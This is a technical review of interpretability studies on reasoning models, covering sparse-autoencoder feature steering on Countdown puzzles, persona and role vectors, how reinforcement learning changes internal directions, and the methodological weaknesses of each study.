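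## Steering experiments: amplifying a conversational feature inside the network

Fine-tuning on dialogues changes many of a model's behaviors at once, so it is hard to tell which change helps. Steering is narrower because the parameters stay fixed and the experimenter adds a single direction to the network's activations while it generates text. Kim and colleagues used steering to test whether making a model more conversational also makes it better at Countdown.

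The steering experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, one of the distilled models. It can therefore show how conversational text affects a model that can already produce it, but not whether accuracy-only training leads a model to produce such text.

### Choosing one feature among 32,768

The sparse autoencoder learned its 32,768 features from SlimPajama, a large general-purpose text collection. To find the conversational ones, Kim and colleagues gathered, for each feature, about 50 passages in which it was active. A judge model scored every passage on a scale from a single person's thought to a conversation. A feature's conversation ratio is the share of its activations that occur in conversational passages.

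They kept features with a conversation ratio above 50% that were active within the first four tokens of a sentence at least half the time. From these they chose feature 30939, which another judge model summarised as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". It is active on words such as "Oh!" in conversation. Its ratio is 65.7%, in the 99th percentile, and it is active on 0.016% of tokens.

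A ratio based on 50 passages has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and about a third of this feature's activations were not conversational. Roughly 330 features must have had a ratio at least as high. Kim and colleagues justify their choice by citing research in which expressions of surprise signal a change of perspective between speakers. They do not report how many features passed both filters, or whether they tried steering others first. If they tried others, the result is for an unusually effective conversational feature rather than a typical one.

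### Accuracy doubles in one direction and barely falls in the other

The experimenters multiplied the direction of feature 30939 by a steering strength and added the result to the activity at layer 15 at every token. They tried seven strengths from −15 to +15 on 1,024 Countdown puzzles. Accuracy dropped at both extremes, which they attribute to excessive steering, so they analysed only the range from −10 to +10. The model solved 27.1% of the puzzles without steering, 54.8% at +10 and 23.8% at −10.

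The judge also counted behaviours in the traces. These are the average changes per trace relative to no steering:

| Behaviour | At +10 | At −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +2.20 | −0.83 |
| Perspective shift | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 |
| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 |
| Subgoal setting | +0.62 | −0.17 |
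| Backward chaining | +0.81 | −0.35 |

The figures for the first four behaviours control for trace length, while those for the last four are plain differences between paired traces.

Adding the direction clearly changes how the model writes and how often it succeeds. The results at −10 give less support to the idea that dialogue drives success. Negative steering removed more than one conflict, almost one perspective shift and two verifications from the average trace, yet the model solved only about 34 fewer puzzles out of 1,024. Those behaviours therefore seem to have contributed little to its unsteered performance. But steering at −10 is not simply the reverse of steering at +10, because the feature is usually inactive and leaves nothing to subtract. Negative steering mostly pushes the network in the direction opposite to the feature, which may have effects of its own.

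Kim and colleagues used a mediation analysis to divide the gain at +10 into two parts. An indirect effect of 0.066 passes through the four cognitive strategies in the lower half of the table. The remaining 0.228, more than three quarters of the total, is the direct effect, which they interpret as conversational features enabling better exploration of possible solutions. However, the analysis did not include the conversational behaviours as mediators, so it does not estimate how much of the gain came through dialogue, and the direct effect could have other causes.

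### What else could have doubled the accuracy

Kim and colleagues show the model's reasoning traces for one puzzle at three steering strengths. The model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The traces at −10 and 0 are short, and both answers are wrong. The unsteered model (strength 0) uses numbers it was not given, such as 2.5 and 1.5. At +10, the model begins "Okay, so I have this problem", then works through a long series of attempts marked by "Hmm" and "Wait" before finding (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

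The long trace is in the style that the distilled model learned from R1. The unsteered baseline looks odd because a model trained to imitate R1 would normally write this way without steering. The prompt may have led it to answer briefly, and amplifying a word like "Oh!" may have returned it to its usual long reasoning. If so, the direction controls a whole learned style, and the conversational tone is only one part of it.

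Extra attempts alone could explain a gain of this size. If attempts were independent, making about 2.5 times as many would raise the chance of success from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the steered trace in the example shows a far larger increase in attempts. The large increase in verification also fits this explanation, since a model that tries more sums has more results to check.

Further controls would help separate these explanations. The experimenters could start the unsteered model's trace with "Okay, so" and let it continue, or make it keep trying until its traces are as long as the steered ones. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiment, a stock sentence beginning with "Wait" was enough to raise a small Qwen model's accuracy, so a simple prompt could plausibly match the effect of steering. The scoring could also be stricter. Kim and colleagues had a language model judge whether the final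 answer matched the target, but their stated criterion doesn't include using only the permitted numbers. A short program could check both the answer and the numbers used.

### Comparison with random features

Almost any large disturbance might move a model away from a poor default, so Kim and colleagues also steered with 300 conversational and 300 non-conversational features chosen at random, and had the model solve 16 puzzles with each. They set each feature's steering strength to twice its highest activation in the text sample.

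Average accuracy was 4.17 percentage points higher when steering with a random conversational feature than with a random non-conversational one (95% CI 1.6 to 6.8). Feature 30939 improved accuracy much more than either group. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have worked equally well.

Feature 30939 raised accuracy by 27.7 points, more than six times the average difference between the two groups. Most of its effect must therefore come from something more specific than being conversational, such as its link to surprise or to the opening words of R1's long traces.

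Even the 4.17 points may not be due to conversation. The conversational features had to have an above-average conversation ratio and tend to be active near the start of a sentence, while the non-conversational ones only needed a below-average ratio. The groups therefore differ in two ways, and words that start sentences, such as "So", "But" and "Wait", can steer the rest of a trace even if it contains no conversation. Kim and colleagues could have avoided this problem by applying the sentence-start filter to both groups.

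Each feature was tested on 16 puzzles, so a single solved puzzle changes the measured accuracy by 6.25 points, and the results for individual features are very noisy. Some of the random features may work as well as feature 30939, but they can't be identified reliably with so few puzzles.

### Why a successful edit does not reveal the normal mechanism

Even if further controls confirmed the gain, that would not show whether the unsteered model uses this feature when it reasons well. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that a controlled edit supports a causal claim about the edit itself, but explaining the unmodified model requires further evidence.

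They illustrate the difference with a direction made of two components. The first is active when a concept is present but has no effect on later layers. The second can change the output but is normally inactive. An edit along the combined direction uses the first component's signal to activate the second, so the model's answer changes through a route the model never uses on its own. Something similar could happen with feature 30939. It is active on about one in 6,250 tokens of ordinary text, but the experimenters added its direction at every token.

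Kim and colleagues added the feature's direction to the network's original activity, which preserves the part of that activity the autoencoder misses. This avoids a common problem with replacing the activity with the autoencoder's rebuilt version. The rebuilt version is never exact, so using it damages the model in ways unrelated to the chosen feature.

The steering experiments did not include a comparison with a direction found without an autoencoder, such as the average difference in activity between long and short traces. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, on which a simple difference of averages scored 84.5 and an autoencoder-based version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not come from the autoencoder alone, but it is still a good reason to test a simple baseline. If steering with the difference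 between long and short traces improved Countdown accuracy as much as feature 30939 does, there would be less reason to describe the effect as social.

### Coverage and entropy as measures of inner diversity

Kim and colleagues also used steering to look for personas and expertise inside the network. A judge model scored how closely GPT-4o-mini's short description of each feature related to personality traits and to domain expertise. They labeled features that scored above 50, which gave 5,455 personality-related features (17%) and 15,436 expertise-related ones (47%).

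Coverage is the number of different features with a given label that are active anywhere in a trace. With steering at +10, coverage rose by about 316 features for personality and 391 for expertise, after controlling for the puzzle and the logarithm of trace length.

Entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread across features. The article prints the formula as

H = − Σ_f a_f log a_f

where a_f is the number of tokens on which feature *f* is active. Shannon entropy requires proportions, so each count should first be divided by the total. Suppose two features are active on three tokens each. Their proportions are both one half, which gives an entropy of 0.69 using natural logarithms. With the raw counts, the printed formula gives −6.6, and it becomes more negative as more features become active. The reported increases, 0.262 for personality and 0.096 for expertise, are about the size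 one would expect from proportions. Kim and colleagues probably normalised the counts in their calculation and left this step out of the formula. If they also used natural logarithms, the increases correspond to about 30% and 10% more equally active features.

Neither measure distinguishes a society of experts from more varied writing. Nearly half of the features count as expertise-related, so almost any text with a wider vocabulary will activate more of them. The experiment lacks a comparison with the features that received neither label. If their coverage rose just as much, the result would reflect general variety rather than anything specific to personality or expertise.

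The figures give some sign of a tilt towards personality. Expertise-related features outnumber personality-related ones by almost three to one in the full set, but by only about 1.2 to one in the increase under steering. This could simply be because the steered traces are chattier. The personality-related feature that rose most is described as "informal expressions of confusion or frustration regarding societal issues", and it may be responding to "Hmm" and "Wait".

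Trace length remains a concern even though the regression controls for it. If steered traces are nearly always much longer than unsteered ones, as in the published example, the regression has few traces of similar length to compare, so its estimate depends on the assumed relationship between length and the outcome. Cutting every trace to the same number of tokens would be simpler.

There may also be a mechanical cause. Kim and colleagues both steered and measured feature activity at layer 15, and they do not say whether they switched off the steering before measuring. If they left it on, the added direction would appear in the measurements and could activate any feature that responds to similar directions. Running the finished text through the unsteered network would remove this effect.

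### The labels do not fit what the features do

The supplement lists the 16 features in each category that became more active after steering. Of the 16 expertise-related features, 13 have descriptions about mathematics, such as "numeric values and their mathematical operations". A model that tries more sums will activate these features more often, so their increased activity reflects more arithmetic rather than additional kinds of expertise.

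Of the others, one is labeled as relating to alternative medicine and another to automotive engineering. Both were already quite active on the number puzzles before steering, so their labels cannot accurately describe what they respond to here. They also have the highest expertise scores in the list, 95 out of 100.

Features 26139 and 14476 appear in both lists, with identical measurements but different descriptions:

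| Feature | Description in the personality list | Description in the expertise list |
|---|---|---|
| 26139 | Social interaction and community engagement | Integers and their properties |
| 14476 | Emotional or sensational themes in narratives | Quantities and their units |

On an arithmetic puzzle, the mathematical descriptions are far more plausible. Yet the main text uses both features as two of its three examples of personality-related features that steering activates. They may be listed twice because of a processing error, or because a single feature can respond to several unrelated things. Either way, the counts of personality-related features probably include some that respond to numbers.

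### A model reading another model's text

Kim and colleagues also compared models by feeding traces written by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama models into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recording its feature activity at layer 16. R1's traces activated a wider range of personality- and expertise-related features, and did so more evenly. They present this result as agreement between their text and activation analyses.

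But the same text produces the same activity in the model reading it whether R1, a person or a template produced it, so the comparison gives no information about R1's own activity. Kim and colleagues don't describe adjusting for length in this comparison either, even though R1's traces are much longer than V3's.

### Whether "reasoning features" respond to reasoning or to words

Other researchers had already used sparse autoencoders to look for features connected with reasoning itself. They usually compare feature activity on reasoning traces and on ordinary text, then keep the features that differ most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features track reasoning or only the words that come with it.

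They begin with a simplified mathematical argument for why an autoencoder might favour words. Suppose the activity during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as "wait", which always points in the same direction and has size *a*. The other is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, with typical size *b*, spread evenly over *n* other directions. An autoencoder that pays a penalty λ for feature activity ignores any component smaller than λ/2 and shrinks the rest by that amount. On average, the share of the varied part's energy (its squared size) that survives is at most

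√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2b

For example, let *a* and *b* both be 1, λ be 0.5 and *n* be 100. The cue keeps three quarters of its size. The varied part has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction, below the cutoff of 0.25, so at most 1.4% of its energy survives. The autoencoder then has a clear feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the reasoning around it. The argument assumes that reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, which may not be true of real networks. Ma and colleagues offer the argument only as motivation for their experiments.

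The researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. If a feature tracks reasoning, adding "wait" to a passage with no reasoning should have little effect on the feature's activation.

Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. This cutoff was lenient, since a feature counted as responding if the most successful of several ways of inserting the words produced even a small effect (0.2 standard deviations). In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Kim and colleagues steered, 77 of the 100 features responded when the reasoning traces came from mathematics, and 46 of these showed a large effect. With traces on general questions, 59 responded and 25 of these showed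 a large effect.

Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination, 248 in all. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a description of what the feature detected, then searched for up to ten rounds for counterexamples showing that it did not detect reasoning. It wrote passages without reasoning that should activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature would not activate. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

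None of the 248 features passed, which is striking, but the test is severe. A capable adversary with ten rounds may fool almost any single feature, including one that tracks a concept fairly well. Running the same procedure on features for a simpler, well-understood concept would show how often a good feature passes. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to individual features and allow that a network could represent reasoning across many features.

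They included a small steering test with three features in another model, Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. These are its accuracies on AIME problems and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Feature amplified | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract calls the changes minimal, which understates some of them. GPQA has four options per question, so a score of 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The steered model was probably failing to give usable answers, and the steering may have been too strong, as it was at ±15 in Countdown.

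None of this contradicts the gain that Kim and colleagues measured. Ma and colleagues did not test feature 30939, and they used a different autoencoder at a different layer. Kim and colleagues also selected their feature for conversation and describe it as a marker of surprise, so a response to "Oh!" is unsurprising. The criticism applies to the inference that this marker signals a change of perspective between inner speakers. As Ma and colleagues explain, steering a "wait" feature can make a model write "wait" more often, and the model may then backtrack because it has learned what usually follows that word, even if the feature does not represent backtracking.

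### Features that cover whole passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Beyond Token Scale*. They accept the problem but attribute it to the size of the unit that autoencoders work on. A standard autoencoder learns to rebuild the activity for one token at a time, which rewards it for recording individual words. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the activity over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an autoencoder to rebuild the average.

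They tested their features on passages such as "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which describes backtracking without the usual cue words. Their version detected 66% of such passages, while two token-level autoencoders detected fewer than 5%. It also rarely flagged passages with cue words but no reasoning, such as "Please wait by the entrance". On the original passages, which included the cue words, one of the token-level autoencoders performed best.

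So at least some features can follow the meaning of a passage across different wordings, and the failures that Ma and colleagues found may be partly due to the tool they tested. But a feature that detects a change of plan in a passage may not be one the model uses to change plans. Wang and colleagues judged steering by whether the text moved towards a feature's described concept, not by whether the model solved more problems.

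Their network was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a base model, so it could already represent backtracking in this sense before any reasoning training. A useful next experiment would apply passage-level features to checkpoints from an accuracy-only run, to see whether the activity for backtracking or disagreement increases even if the words for it don't become more frequent.

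## Measuring role-related activity while a model reasons

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers thousands of features to interpret. They can also start with a named trait and look for the direction of activity that goes with it, called a persona vector. This allows a more direct test of whether a model's activity differs between, say, planning and checking.

### How researchers make a persona vector

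Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2025. Researchers write one prompt that induces a trait and another that inhibits it, then have the model answer questions under both. A judge model removes responses that fail to show the intended behaviour. At a chosen layer, the researchers average the activity over each set of responses and subtract:

v = mean activity (trait induced) − mean activity (trait inhibited)

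*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that the whole procedure can run automatically from a plain description of the trait. To follow the trait through a text, researchers project the activity *a* at each token *t* onto the vector:

s_t = (v · a_t) / ‖v‖

Suppose a network's activity consisted of only two numbers. If they average (3, 1) when the model writes as a planner and (1, 1) when it avoids planning, the planning vector is the difference, (2, 0). Projecting a token's activity of (1.5, 4) onto that vector's direction gives a planning score of 1.5. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both cases.

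The vector captures every difference between the two sets of responses, not only the trait it is named after. For example, a model told to respond "like a strategic planner" may write more numbered lists, and the planner vector will then partly represent list-writing. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that "persona" has no precise definition in this literature and is used interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character".

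The textbook describes ten such vectors for the Big Five personality traits, two for each trait. Researchers could use them to check the personality scores that Kim and colleagues obtained from a judge model. If a trace really moves from an agreeable voice to a disagreeable one, activity along the agreeableness vectors should change at the same point.

### Eight roles in four models

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) applied the method to reasoning. They turned the episodes of Schoenfeld's theory into eight roles: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. The monitor tracks progress and notices confusion, and the arbiter commits to an answer. They projected every token onto all eight directions and call the resulting eight curves for each trace a polylogue. They say the word is shorthand and does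 not imply discrete agents or voices in the model.

The experiments used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is instruction-tuned, and the other three are reasoning models. None of them meets the accuracy-only condition:

- Qwen trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on millions of examples, then used reinforcement learning that included a reward model for qualities such as helpfulness, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).
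- DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by fine-tuning the base model Qwen2.5-14B on its 800,000 examples.
- Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning its Phi-4 model on demonstrations from OpenAI's o3-mini, as the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes.
- NVIDIA gave Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B three stages of supervised fine-tuning and two rounds of preference optimisation. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), only the largest model in the family received reinforcement learning for reasoning.

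The study can therefore show what role-related activity looks like in models that mostly learned to reason by imitation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a related model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had a further short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers in mathematics. Comparing it with Phi-4-reasoning would have come close to isolating the effect of that reward.

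### Agreement between the activity and the text

Averaged over many responses, the interpreter direction is strongest at the start of a trace, the explorer and solver directions are active in the middle, and the arbiter direction is strongest at the end. To test whether the directions match the text of individual paragraphs, Herrmann and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assign one role to each paragraph. They then ranked the eight directions by their average activity in that paragraph, after rescaling the scores so that a direction would not rank first merely because its scores were generally larger.

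A paragraph scores 1 if the direction for its labelled role ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on down to 1/8. A random ranking would average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) / 8 ≈ 0.34

A tougher baseline ignores the activity and always ranks the roles by how common their labels are.

| Model | Label-frequency baseline | Role directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 |
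| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The role directions beat the frequency baseline in two of the four models, and in one of those by only 0.01. The baseline has an advantage because it uses label frequencies, which the rescaled activity scores do not take into account. All three reasoning models score well above the random score of 0.34, so the directions carry some information about the labels.

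Much of that information may be about position in the trace. Interpreter labels dominate the first paragraphs and arbiter labels dominate the last, so a direction that tracked only position would also score above chance. Herrmann and colleagues did not include a position-only baseline.

Agreement is at chance in the instruction-tuned model, but the difference from the distilled model may come from the layer used rather than from training on long reasoning traces. The directions come from very different depths in the four networks. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the selected direction comes from layer 0, at the very start of the network, where activity mostly reflects the current token. For the distilled model, it comes from layer 23.

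Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct differs from the reasoning models much more in its text than in its activity. Almost no paragraphs in the middle of its responses are labelled as exploring, yet the explorer direction remains active there, as it does in the reasoning models. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the model may be exploring without writing it down, or that the direction may not be specific to exploring. The second explanation assumes less about the model, and the direction's weak agreement with the labels makes it more likely.

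### Predicting which answers are correct

If the curves track something important about reasoning, they should help predict whether the answer is right. For each response, Herrmann and colleagues calculated each role's average activity in 20 successive parts of the trace, along with summaries such as how much each curve varied and where it ended. They used the resulting 186 numbers per response to fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

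Herrmann and colleagues compared the predictions from the eight role directions with predictions from two other measurements. One replaced the role directions with eight random directions and kept everything else the same. The other used the network's activity at the last token, reduced to 128 numbers. The role directions predicted almost as well as the last-token activity, but not clearly better than the random directions. The researchers conclude that they cannot attribute the predictive signal to the meaning of the roles.

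The paper still uses the role directions to interpret the predictions. In the distilled model, the strongest sign of a wrong answer is high monitor activity at the final token. Its coefficient is −0.74, so an increase of one standard deviation roughly halves the odds of a correct answer (e^−0.74 ≈ 0.48). The next largest coefficient is 0.16. In Phi-4-reasoning, high analyst activity at the end is associated with wrong answers and high arbiter activity with correct ones.

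A token limit may explain this pattern. Herrmann and colleagues capped each sequence at 3,072 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. A trace that reaches the limit stops in the middle of checking or analysis and usually has no final answer to grade. At its last token, monitor or analyst activity would be high and arbiter activity low, and the answer would count as wrong. The instruction-tuned model writes shorter responses, and none of its five strongest predictors comes from the final token.

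The accuracies also suggest truncation. Both 14-billion-parameter reasoning models scored below Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Herrmann and colleagues use as their non-reasoning baseline. If the regression mainly detects unfinished traces, that would explain why random directions work nearly as well, because activity in the middle of a calculation differs from activity after an answer in many directions. The paper does not report how many traces reached the limit. Repeating the analysis on completed traces would show whether truncation explains the result.

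### Steering one role in one part of the trace

Herrmann and colleagues then used the regression to choose an intervention. They took the five strongest links between a role and a part of the trace. For each link, they added the role's direction during that part if the link was positive and subtracted it if the link was negative. For example, they might amplify the interpreter at the beginning and the arbiter near the end. They tested this on 504 new questions.

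| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% | +4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% | +11 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% | −73 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% | +22 |

They report no significance estimates and advise caution about the smaller gains. Both conditions use the same questions, so a rough test of significance depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. At the usual 5% level, the gain of 22 would be significant only if fewer than about 126 answers changed in either direction, and the gain of 11 only if fewer than about 32 did. Phi-4-reasoning's loss of 73 would be significant even if all 504 answers had changed, so it is the only effect that can be shown to be significant from the published figures.

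If the gains are real, they could also come from the model finishing sooner. In one example from the paper, steering the distilled model towards the arbiter in the fourth paragraph of its response makes it commit to a solution and stop. Under a tight token limit, this would let the model complete some answers that would otherwise be cut off, whether or not its reasoning improved. The paper compares steered responses only with unsteered ones. Steering with random directions in the same paragraphs, or instructing the model to be brief, would help to show whether the gains come from better reasoning or from stopping earlier.

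The steering may have been too strong for Phi-4-reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues set its strength at 2.5, the highest of the five values they tried, compared with 0.5 for the Nemotron model. They had also chosen the layers and strengths in an earlier phase of the project, using a different set of personas that included creativity and agreeableness. They recommend repeating the selection with the eight roles and reading the steered outputs to see whether the model became less fluent or was steered at the wrong moment.

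The researchers acknowledge that no human annotators checked the judge model that labelled the paragraphs and helped select the layers. All the questions were multiple-choice and in English, so the curves could look different on open-ended tasks.

### How many dimensions the roles occupy

The eight role names may not correspond to eight different patterns of activity. If the verifier and monitor directions were identical, for instance, both names would refer to the same pattern. Herrmann and colleagues measured this overlap using effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions there are in a set of vectors.

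The calculation starts by stacking the vectors into a matrix and finding its singular values σ_i. Each squared value gives the amount of the vectors' total size that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

r = (Σ σ_i²)² / Σ σ_i⁴

Two vectors of length 1 at right angles have squared singular values of 1 and 1, so r = 2² / (1 + 1) = 2. If they point the same way, the values are 2 and 0, and r = 2² / 4 = 1. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the values are 1.6 and 0.4, and r = 4 / 2.72 ≈ 1.47, so the two vectors count as about one and a half directions.

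For eight roles, the maximum is 8. The table also gives the layer selected for each model and the average distance between pairs of roles, defined as 1 − |cosine|.

| Model | Layer | Average distance | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0 | 0.73 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 | 0.52 | 2.83 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 9 | 0.58 | 2.68 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 31 | 0.45 | 1.85 |

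The distilled model has a lower effective rank than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (2.83 against 3.74), and its roles are closer together. This is the opposite of what one would expect if learning to reason produced a team of specialists. Both models descend from Qwen2.5-14B, so the comparison is better matched than most, but they were trained differently after the base model, and neither is an earlier version of the other. The directions also come from different layers, and directions from layer 0 and layer 23 could differ in rank even within one network.

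The low ranks may be partly an artefact of the method. Herrmann and colleagues note that all the vectors come from the same prompt template, which can by itself lower the effective rank because the template's contribution appears in every vector. They leave open whether the low ranks reflect the structure of reasoning, overlap in the meanings of the chosen roles, or the prompts.

Differences in vector length may also distort the effective rank, which gives more weight to longer vectors. The paper does not mention scaling them to equal length. Eight perpendicular vectors have an effective rank of only 256/88 ≈ 2.9 if one is three times as long as the others, even though no two overlap. The pairwise distances are not affected by vector length, and they also show more overlap in the reasoning models.

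Averaged across the models, the solver and the verifier are among the closest pairs, at 0.25. These are the two roles that would most need to be distinct in a debate inside the network. However, the measure ignores sign, so the two directions could be nearly opposite instead of nearly identical. Opposite directions would fit a contrast between proposing and checking fairly well.

Roles unrelated to reasoning also fit in a compact space. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, made vectors for 275 characters, from engineers to ghosts, in three instruction-tuned models. After they subtracted the average vector, which removes much of what the prompts share, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation. Models can thus play hundreds of characters using combinations of a few directions, so a low rank for eight related roles is weak evidence about how many roles a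 model can perform.

Directions for specific behaviours may be easier to separate. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that behaviours such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples mostly correspond to distinct directions in models distilled from R1. Amplifying or suppressing a direction changed how often the behaviour appeared. This is better evidence for the activity claim than the eight roles provide, but these behaviours are kinds of reasoning step, and a model doesn't need a separate character to produce each one.

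### Directions before and after reinforcement learning

Several 2026 studies have compared directions before and after training, but none tracks planner or verifier directions through an accuracy-only run that starts from a base model.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3-7B. Base models do not reliably follow instructions to adopt a trait, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the prompts and asked how Alex would act. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors at the end of pretraining, yet adding them to the fully trained model could still bring out the trait.

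OLMo-3's developers followed pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, weakened the vectors' effect most. Reinforcement learning weakened it only slightly more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates these directions and later training adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. They tested whether existing directions still worked, so their method would not have revealed a new direction created by later training.

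Lu and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, using responses written by the instruction-tuned version as the text for both. They found nearly identical main directions for the 275 characters. This shows that the base model already distinguishes the characters when it reads them, but it doesn't show that the base model would write them in the same way.

The most direct comparison of training methods comes from Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics or programming, either by imitation or by GRPO with a reward for correct solutions. Before and after training, they measured directions for seven concepts, including sycophancy, self-awareness and power-seeking. For each one, they calculated

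distance between opposite examples after training / distance before training

A ratio below 1 means that the network separates the two sides of the concept less than it did before. Imitation reduced this separation for several concepts, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it. Behaviour also changed more after imitation, by an average of 4.96 percentage points on alignment tests, compared with 1.53 points after reinforcement learning.

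In this setting, rewarding correct answers did little to make the models' existing traits more or less distinct. But Elcock and colleagues recorded activity at the last token before the response began, so they could not have detected a role that becomes active only partway through a trace.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes without choosing the traits in advance. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activity from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints from GRPO training on mathematics, so that each feature referred to the same direction in every checkpoint. Most of the change involved about ten features in the late layers. Features that responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the boundaries between steps grew stronger, while features for the objects in the problem and for connecting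 text grew weaker.

Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its accuracy under strict marking from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Strict marking requires the answer to be in the right format. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored, so early training had mainly taught the model to present answers it could already find. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy with format ignored from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the reasoning somewhat.

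None of the features Du and colleagues list resembles a persona. However, they trained the autoencoder on activity at the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed a feature for disagreement that appears only during reasoning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models, to compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. Most features were about equally strong in both, and features specific to one model were rare.

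A direction can stay the same through training and still acquire new effects. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that is linked to backtracking. Adding it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in which Kim and colleagues steered feature 30939, made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. Training had connected an existing direction to a new behaviour, and comparing the directions alone would not have revealed this change.

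In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steering did produce reasoning steps in a base model, but the researchers had optimised each vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at points where the two disagreed. The base model could evidently take reasoning steps when steered with such vectors, even if the direction that Ward and colleagues found did not yet lead to them. Ward and colleagues studied a distilled model, so it remains unknown whether a reward for correct answers alone would also connect that direction to reasoning steps.

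## Studies of network components: experts, attention heads and neurons

A role direction is a pattern of activity across a whole layer, so finding one does not show that a separate part of the network does planning or checking. Researchers looking for such parts have mostly studied the "experts" in mixture-of-experts models, attention heads and single neurons. Few of them were looking for voices or personas, but their results are directly relevant to the specialist claim.

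### Four tests for a specialist

It makes sense to call part of a network a specialist if it passes four tests:

- It is active mainly during one kind of work.
- Removing it harms mainly that work, while removing some other part does the reverse.
- It does the same work on many different problems.
- It works partly from information that other parts do not have.

The test about information reflects why people consult both an accountant and a chemist, since each knows things the other doesn't. A part of a network could have separate information because it receives a different input or because its weights store different facts.

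The removal test is the most demanding. Suppose an intact model scores 80% on problems that require proposing solutions and 80% on problems that require checking them. Researchers then remove part A or part B. These scores are invented:

| Part removed | Proposing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 35% |
| B | 40% | 78% |

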